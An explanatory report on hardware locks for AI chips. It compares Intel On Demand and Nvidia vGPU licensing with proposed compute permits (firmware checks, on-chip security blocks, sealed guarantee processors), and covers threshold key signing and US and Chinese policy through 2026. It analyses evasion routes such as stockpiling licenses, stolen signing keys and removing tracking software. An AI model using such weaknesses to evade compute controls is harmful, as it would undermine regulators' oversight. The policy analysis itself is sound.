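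Familiarity probably helps Nvidia too, since companies had used license servers for other software for many years. Nvidia's earlier license server software came from Flexera, which specializes in such systems. The LWN reader who wondered how Intel would stop people from copying certificates immediately thought of a license server on the customer's network. Nvidia's floating licenses are also easier to move between machines than Intel's activations were.

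Nvidia's grace periods also make the lock less annoying for paying customers, who can keep working through a brief network failure. Intel's one-time activation was even better in this respect because it did not need a network, so reliability alone cannot explain why Nvidia's system survived and Intel's did not.

Bundled support is another possible reason, and Nvidia's recent treatment of a different product, its 3D simulation and world-building software Omniverse, offers a partial test. According to NVIDIA's *License Server Overview (Legacy)*, Omniverse has been free since May 2026, even for commercial production and redistribution, and customers no longer need its license server. Those who want Nvidia's enterprise support still have to buy an Nvidia AI Enterprise license. Nvidia evidently thought that some Omniverse customers would pay for support even though they could use the software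 without paying.

If vGPU customers valued only support, Nvidia could presumably remove the lock for them too. It has kept the lock, which suggests that it expects to lose money without it. Nvidia does not explain why it treats vGPU and Omniverse differently. It may have wanted more people to try Omniverse, while companies that share GPUs among virtual machines already have a strong reason to pay.

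## Designs that would make an AI chip need a permit

Intel and Nvidia locked hardware to earn more money. In January 2024, two groups of researchers proposed locking AI chips so that a government could control who used them. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, described "operating licenses". A security module would block the chip unless the chip had an up-to-date license key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, proposed a similar mechanism called offline licensing.

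Both reports dealt with export controls. If a chip disappeared, the regulator could stop issuing licenses for it, and the chip would stop working once its last license ran out.

### Intel On Demand as a precedent

Several papers on compute permits mention Intel On Demand to show that a lock of this kind is practical. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as their example of a licensing system in commercial use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues that governments should be able to pause large AI training runs, calls On Demand a "real-world precedent" for offline licensing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, reports that Kulp and colleagues also noted the similarity. CNAS makes the broader claim that hardware operating licenses are "already used in some commercial contexts".

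The agreement among these sources is less independent than it seems, because Kulp is one of O'Gara's co-authors and Ansari is reporting what Kulp's group wrote. The discussions are also very short. O'Gara and colleagues write one sentence about On Demand, and Al Ramiah and colleagues write two.

The basic claim is correct, since Intel did sell processors that checked signed licenses. But Al Ramiah and colleagues overstate Intel's control when they write that On Demand features can be "remotely activated via firmware". The interface Intel documented required someone with access to the server to install a file and restart the machine. Ansari called On Demand "commercially viable" in April 2026, five months after Intel archived its code.

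### License, meter and throttling action

O'Gara and colleagues, following Kulp's group, divide a licensing mechanism into three parts: a license that sets how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttling action that restricts the chip when the allowance runs out. On Demand had signed licenses and a meter, but in the public documents the meter only supports billing.

A designer has to choose what the chip's meter will count. Counting the uses of the chip's arithmetic units would target matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in AI. Counting the data that passes between chips would target training runs that use many chips. Energy and clock cycles are cruder measures, since they show only how much the chip has been running. Several meters would be harder to evade than one, and would let a regulator change the rules if AI developers changed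 their methods.

Nvidia's H100 already counts arithmetic operations and memory accesses, and measures power use and traffic between chips. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a determined owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and the chip's firmware interfaces give access to them.

The throttling action could stop the chip entirely or only slow it down, and could apply to one function or to all of them. In the version by Kulp's group, a chip without a license would fall back to 1 percent of its performance. Unlike a full shutdown, this would let an honest owner whose license had lapsed by mistake use the chip to find out what was wrong. But a dishonest owner could still use many unlicensed chips together. Ten thousand of them at 1 percent could do as much arithmetic as 100 licensed chips, which is far too little to train a leading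 model but may be enough for smaller work.

### A license check in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a specific design for offline licensing. Petrie wanted the simplest version that a chip maker could deliver within a year, if possible as a firmware update to chips it had already sold.

Each license is a small file containing a device ID, a license ID and a number of clock cycles. The regulator signs it. The chip then works as follows:

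1. Secure boot verifies the firmware before the chip starts it.
2. The firmware looks for a license in the chip's non-volatile memory.
3. It checks that the device ID in the license matches the chip's own.
4. It checks that the license ID is higher than that of any license the chip has used before.
5. It checks that the allowance is a sensible number, for example not a negative one.
6. It verifies the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
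7. If a check fails, the chip reports that it needs a license and does no computation. If all the checks succeed, the chip records the license ID as used and then adds the allowance to its meter.
8. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

In step 7, the chip records the license before granting the allowance because the opposite order could let the owner reuse a license if the power failed between the two. With this order, a power failure at that point can only make him lose one.

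Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track time in use. He wanted only to switch chips on or off, so he did not need a meter that could distinguish training from other work. A chip probably has several clocks, and comparing them could reveal tampering.

He expected the change to be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the chip would not have to recognize what kind of program it was running. He estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version.

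### How long a license lasts

Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At an assumed speed of 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second:

- 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days
- 365 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 54 licenses per chip per year

A million chips would need 54 million licenses a year, or fewer than two per second. A computer could easily sign that many, but deciding who should receive them would take much more effort.

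The 6.8 days are running time. If the owner halves the clock speed, the license lasts twice as long but allows no more work. An idle chip still uses up its allowance, and a chip that powers off loses the rest of its current license. But a license the chip has not started to use has no expiry date, so an owner who expected trouble could save licenses for later. Petrie suggests that regulators could require attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing new ones.

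A regulator can also learn little about the size of a training run from a license for one chip. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, one license covers about 5.9 × 10²⁰ operations. According to Ansari, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A run that large would need about 17,000 licenses, which could mean 17,000 chips running for a week. The regulator would have to notice that all those licenses were going to the same developer.

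### The shortage of fuses

The chip needs somewhere safe to record which licenses it has used. Petrie would prefer spare one-time fuses, the type of memory that also protects the firmware version. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits.

A simple counter uses up one fuse bit for each license. Five years is 1,825 days, which gives:

| Spare fuse bits | Average length of a license over five years |
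|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days |
| 100 | 18 days |
| 268 | 6.8 days, as in Petrie's example |

With 100 spare bits, the regulator would have to issue licenses lasting about 18 days, or 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles. If it decided to stop a developer just after a renewal, the developer could keep computing for about 18 more days.

Restarts make the shortage worse, because the unused part of the current license is lost with each one. If an owner had to restart a chip every ten days, each 18-day license would last only ten days, and 100 bits would run out after 1,000 days. The chip could then accept no more licenses, even though its owner had followed every rule.

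Petrie also describes a version for chips with no suitable memory. At startup, the chip would create a request containing random data, and the regulator would sign it. An old signature would not match a new request, so the chip would not need to store a record of past licenses. But the owner could no longer load several licenses in advance.

### What the chip must already have

Petrie lists the security features that his design relies on and rates their importance:

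| Feature | What it protects | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | The license check, by keeping altered or outdated firmware off the chip | High |
| Non-volatile memory that is hard for the owner to change | The device ID and the record of used licenses | High, unless the chip requests a new license at each startup |
| Attestation of the firmware version and license use | The regulator's knowledge of whether the chip is up to date and whether its owner is saving licenses | Medium |
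| Several meters that check one another | The count of work done | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | The physical circuits, by exposing interference or disabling the chip | Medium |

Nvidia's product brief for the H100 says that the chip authenticates its firmware and has rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip has both of the features he rates "high", since rollback protection needs its own secure memory. The inference is reasonable, but he acknowledges that nobody outside Nvidia can tell how much of that memory is free.

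The halting mechanism is the vaguest part of the design. Petrie recognizes that an owner might try to disable it, but says only that the defenses will depend on how the chip maker builds it. Even perfect signatures and meters can't enforce the permit unless the chip can be halted reliably.

Chip owners also have to install the update. A smuggler would have no reason to, and a lawful owner might not want to either. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law, or make it a condition for buying more chips under favorable export rules. Chip makers could make it a condition of the warranty. Chips that had already been smuggled would stay unlocked.

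### No working version yet

By Petrie's estimate, his design could have been in use by 2025 if a chip maker had adopted it. That year, O'Gara and colleagues described research on hardware licensing for AI as "nascent". In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari is more optimistic about licensing that builds on the security hardware already in commercial chips. This approach would take engineering work but no fundamental research, though it would not withstand a state with physical access to the chips.

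Wired (2024) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, and Mithril Security, a startup, had used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorized use of an AI model. Their demonstration, in November 2023, came before Petrie published his design. It controlled access to a model but did not halt a chip.

Without a prototype, Petrie's development times remain estimates, and nobody has shown how the system would behave on thousands of chips doing real work. The lack of a prototype is not strong evidence that the design would fail, because secure boot prevents outside researchers from loading a licensing system onto an H100 to test it. In practice, a realistic test needs Nvidia's cooperation.

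### Thousands of small locks

If the license check is a single piece of firmware, an attacker has only one target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of separate checks into the silicon instead. Each check is a small circuit, called a security block, that also does a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data. If a block stops, the calculations that depend on it go wrong.

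Every block follows the same procedure:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, so it does not perform its part of the work.
2. The block generates a nonce, in this case a random number of 128 bits.
3. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the issuer.
4. The issuer signs a license for each nonce and returns the licenses.
5. The block verifies its license with a public key built into its circuits, then increases its allowance.
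6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working again.

A license therefore works once, in one block. The blocks don't need a list of used licenses, because a license for an old nonce fails the check. They also don't store a balance that the owner could restore after a power cut. This solves the fuse shortage in the 2024 design.

In return, the owner depends more on the issuer. With security blocks, every restart requires new nonces and new licenses, whereas under the firmware design the owner could keep a few spare licenses on the chip and restart it without contacting anyone. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. Longer licenses would keep a data center running if its network failed, but not if the power failed too, because the chips would lose their remaining allowance.

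### Checking the numbers

Petrie estimates that a circuit for verifying signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, and he allows 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

- 10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent

His claim that the blocks would take up less than 1 percent of the chip is therefore plausible, although their share of the transistors may differ somewhat from their share of the area. He expects fitting thousands of blocks into the chip's layout to be the greater difficulty.

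A footnote in the paper overstates about tenfold how many licenses an issuer would sign in five years, a number Petrie uses to show that a nonce is unlikely to repeat. He multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licenses a day, 365 days a year and five years. The result is 3.65 × 10¹², but he gives 36 × 10¹², which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. His conclusion still holds, because the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵ with his figure and 1 in 10²⁶ with the corrected one.

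The number of blocks matters more for communication. Petrie says each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. A nonce takes 16 bytes, so 1,000 blocks would produce 16 kilobytes and 10,000 blocks would produce 160. Petrie acknowledges that an operator with an air-gapped data center might object even to this tiny amount of data. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so the operator could not easily rule out that the chip was sending out secrets.

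With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licenses a day, the issuer would have to produce 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 per second. The firmware design needed fewer than two per second. The issuer could reduce the load by making licenses last longer, which would delay a cutoff, or by using fewer blocks, which would make the lock easier to defeat.

### What each defense protects

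Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret group outside government, with a budget of perhaps $1 billion, from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. His more ambitious goal is to resist a state that openly attacks chips in its possession. The blocks also must not be usable to shut down lawful users or steal their data.

| Defense | What it protects |
|---|---|
| A fresh nonce for every license | The limit on use, because an old license does not work again |
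| A public key built into the circuit | The key itself, which the owner cannot replace; the chip also holds no secret for him to extract |
| Thousands of blocks close to the logic they control | The lock as a whole, because physical changes to it risk ruining the chip |
| Random timing, and detectors that cancel the allowance | The license check, against deliberately caused errors |
| An audit of the chip's layout | The coverage of the lock, by confirming that no useful path avoids the blocks |
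| Inspection of a sample of finished chips | The manufacturing process, against hidden changes |
| Several different block designs | The rest of the lock, if one design turns out to have a flaw |

Having thousands of blocks only helps against an attack that requires separate work on each block. It doesn't help if all the blocks have the same design flaw or somebody steals the signing key, so Petrie proposes using several designs on the same chip. One design replaces the random number with a counter, which would need about 2,000 one-time bits in every block for daily licenses over five years. Another uses a secret key that the block shares with the issuer.

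A third design uses no cryptography. The block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each license must contain 50 that the block selects at random. Five years of roughly monthly licenses would reveal at most half of the secret. Petrie calculates that faking a license would then take about a year at one guess per second. This protection is weak by cryptographic standards, but a flaw in a signature algorithm would not break it.

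Petrie says in his introduction that an attacker would have to defeat "every single" block, but later says "the majority". The number depends on how much of the chip can stop working before the rest becomes useless, which a designer would have to test on an actual chip. Ansari raises a different concern, that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no protective boundary around all of them.

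### A supervisor in a sealed case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the whole AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would handle everything that passed between the chip and the outside world. Trying to open the case would erase the secret keys inside and could also disable the chip permanently.

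This system could require an operating license for all use of the chip or only for certain actions. For example, a developer might need to pass an audit to get a license for a very large training run. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that governments could jointly sign the licenses.

The licenses would expire, so an authority could withdraw permission by not renewing them. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because its owner could block an order to stop.

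An expired license would not have to disable the chip completely. The guarantee processor could fall back on a "baseline ruleset", which the authors compare to a bill of rights. This ruleset might always allow work on small groups of chips, or specific programs that an authority had signed as safe, such as an approved AI model or a common scientific simulation. An owner who lost a license because of a dispute or an administrative error could continue this work. But the authority could not reliably correct a mistake in the baseline, because an owner who benefited from the mistake could refuse the update.

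The guarantee processor could apply much more detailed rules than Petrie's other designs, which can only grant or withhold computation. But Ansari points out that it is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much routing all of the chip's communication through it would slow the chip down. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

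None of the hardware designs could be introduced quickly. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection. According to Ansari, Aarne's group allowed another four years for the chips to become widespread enough. By these estimates, a company that started in October 2026 would finish between 2028 and 2030, and the new chips would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

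### How the designs compare with On Demand and vGPU

The table applies the seven questions for any licensing system to the two commercial products and the three proposals.

| | Intel On Demand | Nvidia vGPU lease | Petrie's firmware design | Petrie's security blocks | Operating license with a guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | Intel or the server maker; not documented | Nvidia approves a pool, and a license server lends from it | One or more regulators | An authority that Petrie leaves open | One authority or several |
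| What does the license name? | One processor | A virtual machine that borrows from the pool | One chip | One nonce from one block | A chip or a particular action |
| What is unavailable without it? | A few accelerators | Most of a virtual GPU's speed | All computation | All computation | Certain actions, or everything outside the baseline |
| Where does the check run? | Processor firmware | Mostly software in the virtual machine | Chip firmware | Thousands of circuits in the chip | A second processor in a sealed case |
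| What does it measure? | Time, for billing | Licenses in use at once | Clock cycles | Operations in each block | Time, and possibly details of the work |
| How does permission end? | No documented end | The lease expires | The allowance runs out or the power goes off | The allowance runs out or the power goes off | The license expires |
| Whom must it stop? | Customers who have not paid | Customers who have not paid | Smugglers and thieves without advanced equipment | A secret $1 billion project, and ideally a state | A state |

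In both On Demand and the firmware design, the issuer signs a file for one particular chip, and firmware on that chip checks it. The two have little in common after that.

Intel On Demand only had to lock a few accelerators, but a compute permit has to control every part of the chip that could do useful work. Secure boot is a better precedent for blocking a whole chip, but it acts only at startup. Nvidia's vGPU software can slow a job that is already running, but the owner can avoid this by using the GPU without virtual machines.

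The difference between a permanent activation and an allowance that runs out is just as large. An On Demand customer who bought a feature needed one license for the life of the processor. Under Petrie's firmware design, a chip in constant use would need about 270 licenses in five years. If it had 10,000 security blocks that each needed two licenses a day, it would need 36.5 million. The owner loses work whenever a license fails to arrive on time. TechInsights' *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* mentions an "ongoing subscription" as an alternative to permanent activation, which sounds more like a renewable permit. But Intel's published license format has no expiry date, so the subscription probably depended on billing and not on the processor.

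Finally, states would have more reason to break a lock on AI chips than companies had to bypass On Demand. A company would have saved the price of an accelerator, while a state that could unlock smuggled AI chips would gain the full use of all of them. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the tamper resistance of firmware licensing as low, partly because well-resourced attackers might get around it.

Ansari argues that it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in the monitoring of nuclear materials, and that governments should not demand an unbreakable lock. This standard is sensible for a treaty under which inspectors regularly visit known data centers. But inspectors would not see the evidence on chips that a state has smuggled and hidden, so the locks on those chips would have to withstand tampering.

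## Who would hold the signing key, and who objects

Intel and Nvidia each decided what to license and to whom. Server makers may have signed some of Intel's licenses, and Nvidia's customers issue leases from their own servers, but neither group could license anything the vendor had not agreed to sell. A customer Intel turned away still had a working Xeon and could buy its next processor from AMD.

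Refusing a compute permit would disable nearly the whole chip. If the law required permits for every advanced AI chip, the owner could not avoid them by changing suppliers. The issuer would also decide who may develop powerful AI, which is a political question. Petrie leaves it out of his paper on security blocks, though he mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible issuers.

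### Four possible issuers

The chip's manufacturer could start soonest, because it already knows each chip's identity and may already run license servers. But Petrie thinks it should probably not decide who gets a license, since denying one would bring it bad publicity. It might also lose a customer. He suggests that the manufacturer could deliver licenses that a regulator had approved, which would use its servers but leave the decisions to the regulator.

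Nvidia's public statements support his concern. In 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts this with a Financial Times investigation, which found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months.

A national regulator has legal authority, and in some countries a company that it refuses can go to court. The US Bureau of Industry and Security already decides who may receive advanced chips. However, Transformer describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained, and its parent, the Commerce Department, can approve the wrong companies. According to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), the department cleared a Chinese firm, New Matrix, to build servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. Reporters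 found the firm's listed address empty and little evidence that it existed. A secure signing key would not have prevented this mistake, because the department would have signed the permits itself. But the department could have refused the next renewal once it learned of the mistake.

If a national regulator held the signing key, owners in other countries would be giving a foreign government power over their data centers. An international body might treat countries more evenly, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create one that all major powers would trust. They hope that open-source, tamper-proof hardware could replace such a body. That hardware could work for checking facts, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit, but it would not settle who deserves a permit when the rules leave room for judgment.

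Several parties could instead each hold a key and sign jointly, so that none of them has to trust a single key holder. Petrie suggests requiring signatures on each license from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that would need approval from several states for a large new training run. Joint control would be slower, and a dispute among the key holders could leave lawful chip owners without licenses.

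The manufacturer may keep a great deal of power under any of these arrangements. In Petrie's firmware design, the manufacturer signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key. The manufacturer, or a dishonest employee with access to its key, could sign a version that accepted a different key or skipped the license check. The guarantee processor has a similar weakness. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months, which would give whoever signed the updates a second way to stop the chip.

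### How threshold signing works

In threshold signing, at least m of n key holders must take part to produce a valid license. In a simple version, each holder has a separate private key, and the chip stores all n public keys and counts the valid signatures.

Another version divides one private key into shares. Suppose the key is 7, although real keys are vastly larger. A computer chooses a curve that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 2x + 3x², and gives each of five holders one point on it:

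(1, 12), (2, 23), (3, 40), (4, 63), (5, 92)

Only one curve of this kind passes through any three of the points, so any three holders can work out the key. The first three holders would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so two points reveal nothing about the key.

The holders can sign without reassembling the key. Each uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into one signature that the chip checks with a single public key. This would suit Petrie's security blocks, since each of the thousands of blocks would still verify only one signature.

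If r holders refuse, n − r remain. They can't issue a permit when n − r is less than m, so the smallest number of refusals that blocks one is n − m + 1. With five holders:

| | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Holders needed to issue a permit | 3 | 4 |
| Different groups of exactly that size | 10 | 5 |
| Refusals that block a permit | 3 | 2 |
| Keys a thief must steal to issue permits | 3 | 4 |
| Lost keys that end all issuing | 3 | 2 |

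Two-thirds of five is 3.3, so Petrie's suggested fraction would mean 4-of-5.

Raising the threshold from three of five holders to four makes it harder for a small group to approve its own secret project, but it also lets any two holders stop everyone else's chips by declining to sign. Because the licenses in Petrie's firmware design name particular chips, those two could also refuse only the licenses for one country's chips. If all five had to sign, any one holder could do either of these things alone.

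Suppose a permit requires signatures from m of n key holders. To prevent any k of them from issuing or blocking a permit on their own, m must satisfy k < m ≤ n − k. With five holders and k = 2, only m = 3 works. Any three of the five can issue a permit, block one, or do both, whatever the threshold.

These numbers hold only if the holders decide independently. If three of the five are close allies, a 3-of-5 threshold lets them issue permits for themselves and refuse everyone else, while the other two can neither issue nor block a permit. Under 4-of-5, the allies need a fourth holder's agreement to issue a permit, but they can still block one, and so can the other two together. The choice of key holders may matter more than the threshold.

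The key holders would have tens of millions of licenses to sign each year, so they would not consider each one. They would probably approve lists of owners and let computers sign. They could then cut off a country just by removing its companies from two lists.

### Stolen and destroyed keys

A thief with enough keys could issue permits even for smuggled chips, but could not use the keys to cancel permits that lawful owners already had, so the theft would not shut down their chips.

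If the signing key were stolen under the firmware design, the manufacturer could release firmware with a new public key and use rollback protection to block the old version. Lawful owners would install it if they needed new permits, but an owner with access to the stolen key would not. The security blocks could not be fixed this way, because nobody can change their public key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were divided equally into 20 batches, the theft of one batch's key would expose 50,000 of them. This helps only if the thief cannot steal the other keys from the same place.

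If the keys were destroyed, nobody could renew the chips' permits, and the chips would stop working when those permits ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using hardware security modules, devices that sign with a key without letting anyone copy it. Each backup would also need protection from theft.

With 3-of-5 threshold signing, the system survives the loss of any two keys, while 4-of-5 survives the loss of only one. It takes as many refusals to block a permit as it takes lost keys to end all issuing, because the chip cannot distinguish a refusal from a lost key. An attacker who only wanted a temporary shutdown could cut the key holders' communications and wait for the current permits to expire.

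### Preventing a seizure of power, or helping one

One argument for permits is that they could stop a small group from using AI to seize power illegitimately. Petrie and colleagues focus on the international version of this risk, in which a leading state uses AI to speed up AI research and gains a massive advantage. Its rivals might attack first to prevent this. If large training runs needed several states' approval, the leading state could not begin one alone on chips that enforced the rule.

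Suppose the executives of an AI company wanted to train a model to help them overthrow their own government. They would need permits for thousands of chips, and an independent regulator could refuse, but only if it suspected them. A permit that counts clock cycles does not show what a chip is computing, so executives with permits for ordinary work could use them for the plot.

Now suppose the plotter is the head of government and controls the regulator. He could refuse renewals to rival companies, universities and the opposition while his own chips kept running. A government can already cut off a domestic data center's electricity or send in the police, but those actions are visible and need more people to cooperate. It usually has no comparable power over data centers abroad, and permits would give it one. A threat not to renew might be enough to change another country's policy.

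Permits protect against a seizure of power only if the people likely to attempt one do not control the issuer. Dividing the signing key among five agencies would add little protection if one leader could replace the heads of all five. Dividing it among separate branches of government or rival states would protect better, though these key holders might block permits for their own reasons.

Owners could protect themselves by storing permits in advance. Petrie treats this as an attack that regulators should prevent, because it delays a shutdown. Six months of stored permits would give a country that fears coercion time to negotiate or find other chips, but could also give a developer breaking the law time to finish training a model. The baseline ruleset, which always leaves some computation available, would limit the harm from a refusal without delaying it, but would protect only the uses that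 its designers had chosen to allow.

### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less advanced AI chip that Nvidia sold in China. According to the English text in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and submit supporting materials. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections.

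The regulator said it was concerned because American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was mature. This is weak evidence of a backdoor in the H20, since Nvidia may have the technology without having built it into that chip. But it shows that merely discussing such mechanisms in the United States can make chips harder to sell in China.

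Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or gave anyone remote access or control. A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, and it is unclear whether the regulator accepted Nvidia's answer. Within two weeks, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing had discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work.

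In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which he wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". His main example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber argues that its backdoor also undermined users' confidence.

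The comparison with Clipper only partly fits compute permits. Stolen Clipper keys could have exposed private communications, whereas a stolen signing key would let a thief use chips but wouldn't reveal anyone's data. Reber also objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge, but a permit system could be public and have an open design. He is right, though, that permits would add a single point of failure if one organization held the only key.

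Reber's objection to outside control is harder to answer. He compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving. A public permit system would still give somebody that control. Reber accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote wipe. Nvidia's vGPU licensing is in between, because customers choose to install the software but cannot keep full speed without a license.

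### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centers, later called Fleet Intelligence, which it described at the time as optional and installed by customers. The software sends readings such as power use and errors to an online service that Nvidia hosts, but it cannot change how a GPU works. Nvidia repeated in the announcement that its GPUs had no hardware tracking or kill switches.

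Nvidia included attestation when it made the software generally available in 2026. The GPU signs measurements of its configuration, and Nvidia's service compares them with the expected values, daily or on request. This works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia's release post describes grouping machines by the site where the customer enrolled them, but does not explain how the software would detect a false location.

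On November 30, 2026, the software stopped being optional for some customers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers, which specialize in renting out AI computing, to use it outside the United States. The software verifies the identity and location of these providers' chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, and Nvidia says it already monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs.

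World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the newly required tool is a small program on the customer's server, not a GPS unit in the chip or a remote shutdown system. A smuggler could presumably remove the program and keep running the GPU, though an auditor might notice that the GPU had disappeared from the reports. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed specific penalties for customers who don't comply.

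### What Congress is considering

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and supporters introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would require location verification and require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion. It would also direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

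The bill does not prescribe a method for verifying location. Transformer describes one in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times its signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. A slow reply is less informative because the network may have caused the delay. Either way, the chip keeps working unless someone adds a separate mechanism to stop it.

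By November 2026, the Senate had put the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures into its version of the annual defense bill. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on December 3, the last committee chairman who had to approve the three measures agreed to include them in the final bill. Congress still had to pass that bill. It has passed one every year for half a century, but individual measures can be dropped late. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort to remove another chip bill, the Gain AI Act.

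The main US measures stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Cleared for the final defense bill, not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress more oversight | Cleared for the final defense bill, not yet law |
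| Match Act | Restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including by allies | Cleared for the final defense bill, not yet law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department regulate the renting of overseas chips | Proposed |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information | Passed by the Senate in May 2026 |
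| Commerce Department remote-access rule | Requires an export license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Issued in November 2026 |

None of these measures, as reported, requires a compute permit. The remote-access rule uses export licenses, which the chip never reads. The Chip Security Act comes closest, because its study of further safeguards could lead to stronger mechanisms. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said that the bill as introduced left open the possibility of remote kill switches. Requiring them would take a further decision after the study, and tracking alone has already been controversial. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible before Nvidia began requiring its own tracking software.

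### Supporters' replies

Petrie argues that permits might let chip makers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. A government might allow a sale if it could later stop the chips from working. The argument is plausible in countries such as Malaysia, where the new export rules could slow business. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia hardware there, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. But he was talking about monitoring, and customers might be less willing to accept an off-switch.

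China is a harder case, although Petrie mentions it specifically. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 because it suspected the chip might have a remote shutdown mechanism, so it would probably object more strongly to a chip that openly had one. Beijing has also been slow to approve H200 purchases, according to The Business Times. In late 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped selling the H200 under license in China. A permit could make the US government more willing to allow a sale but the Chinese government less willing to accept it.

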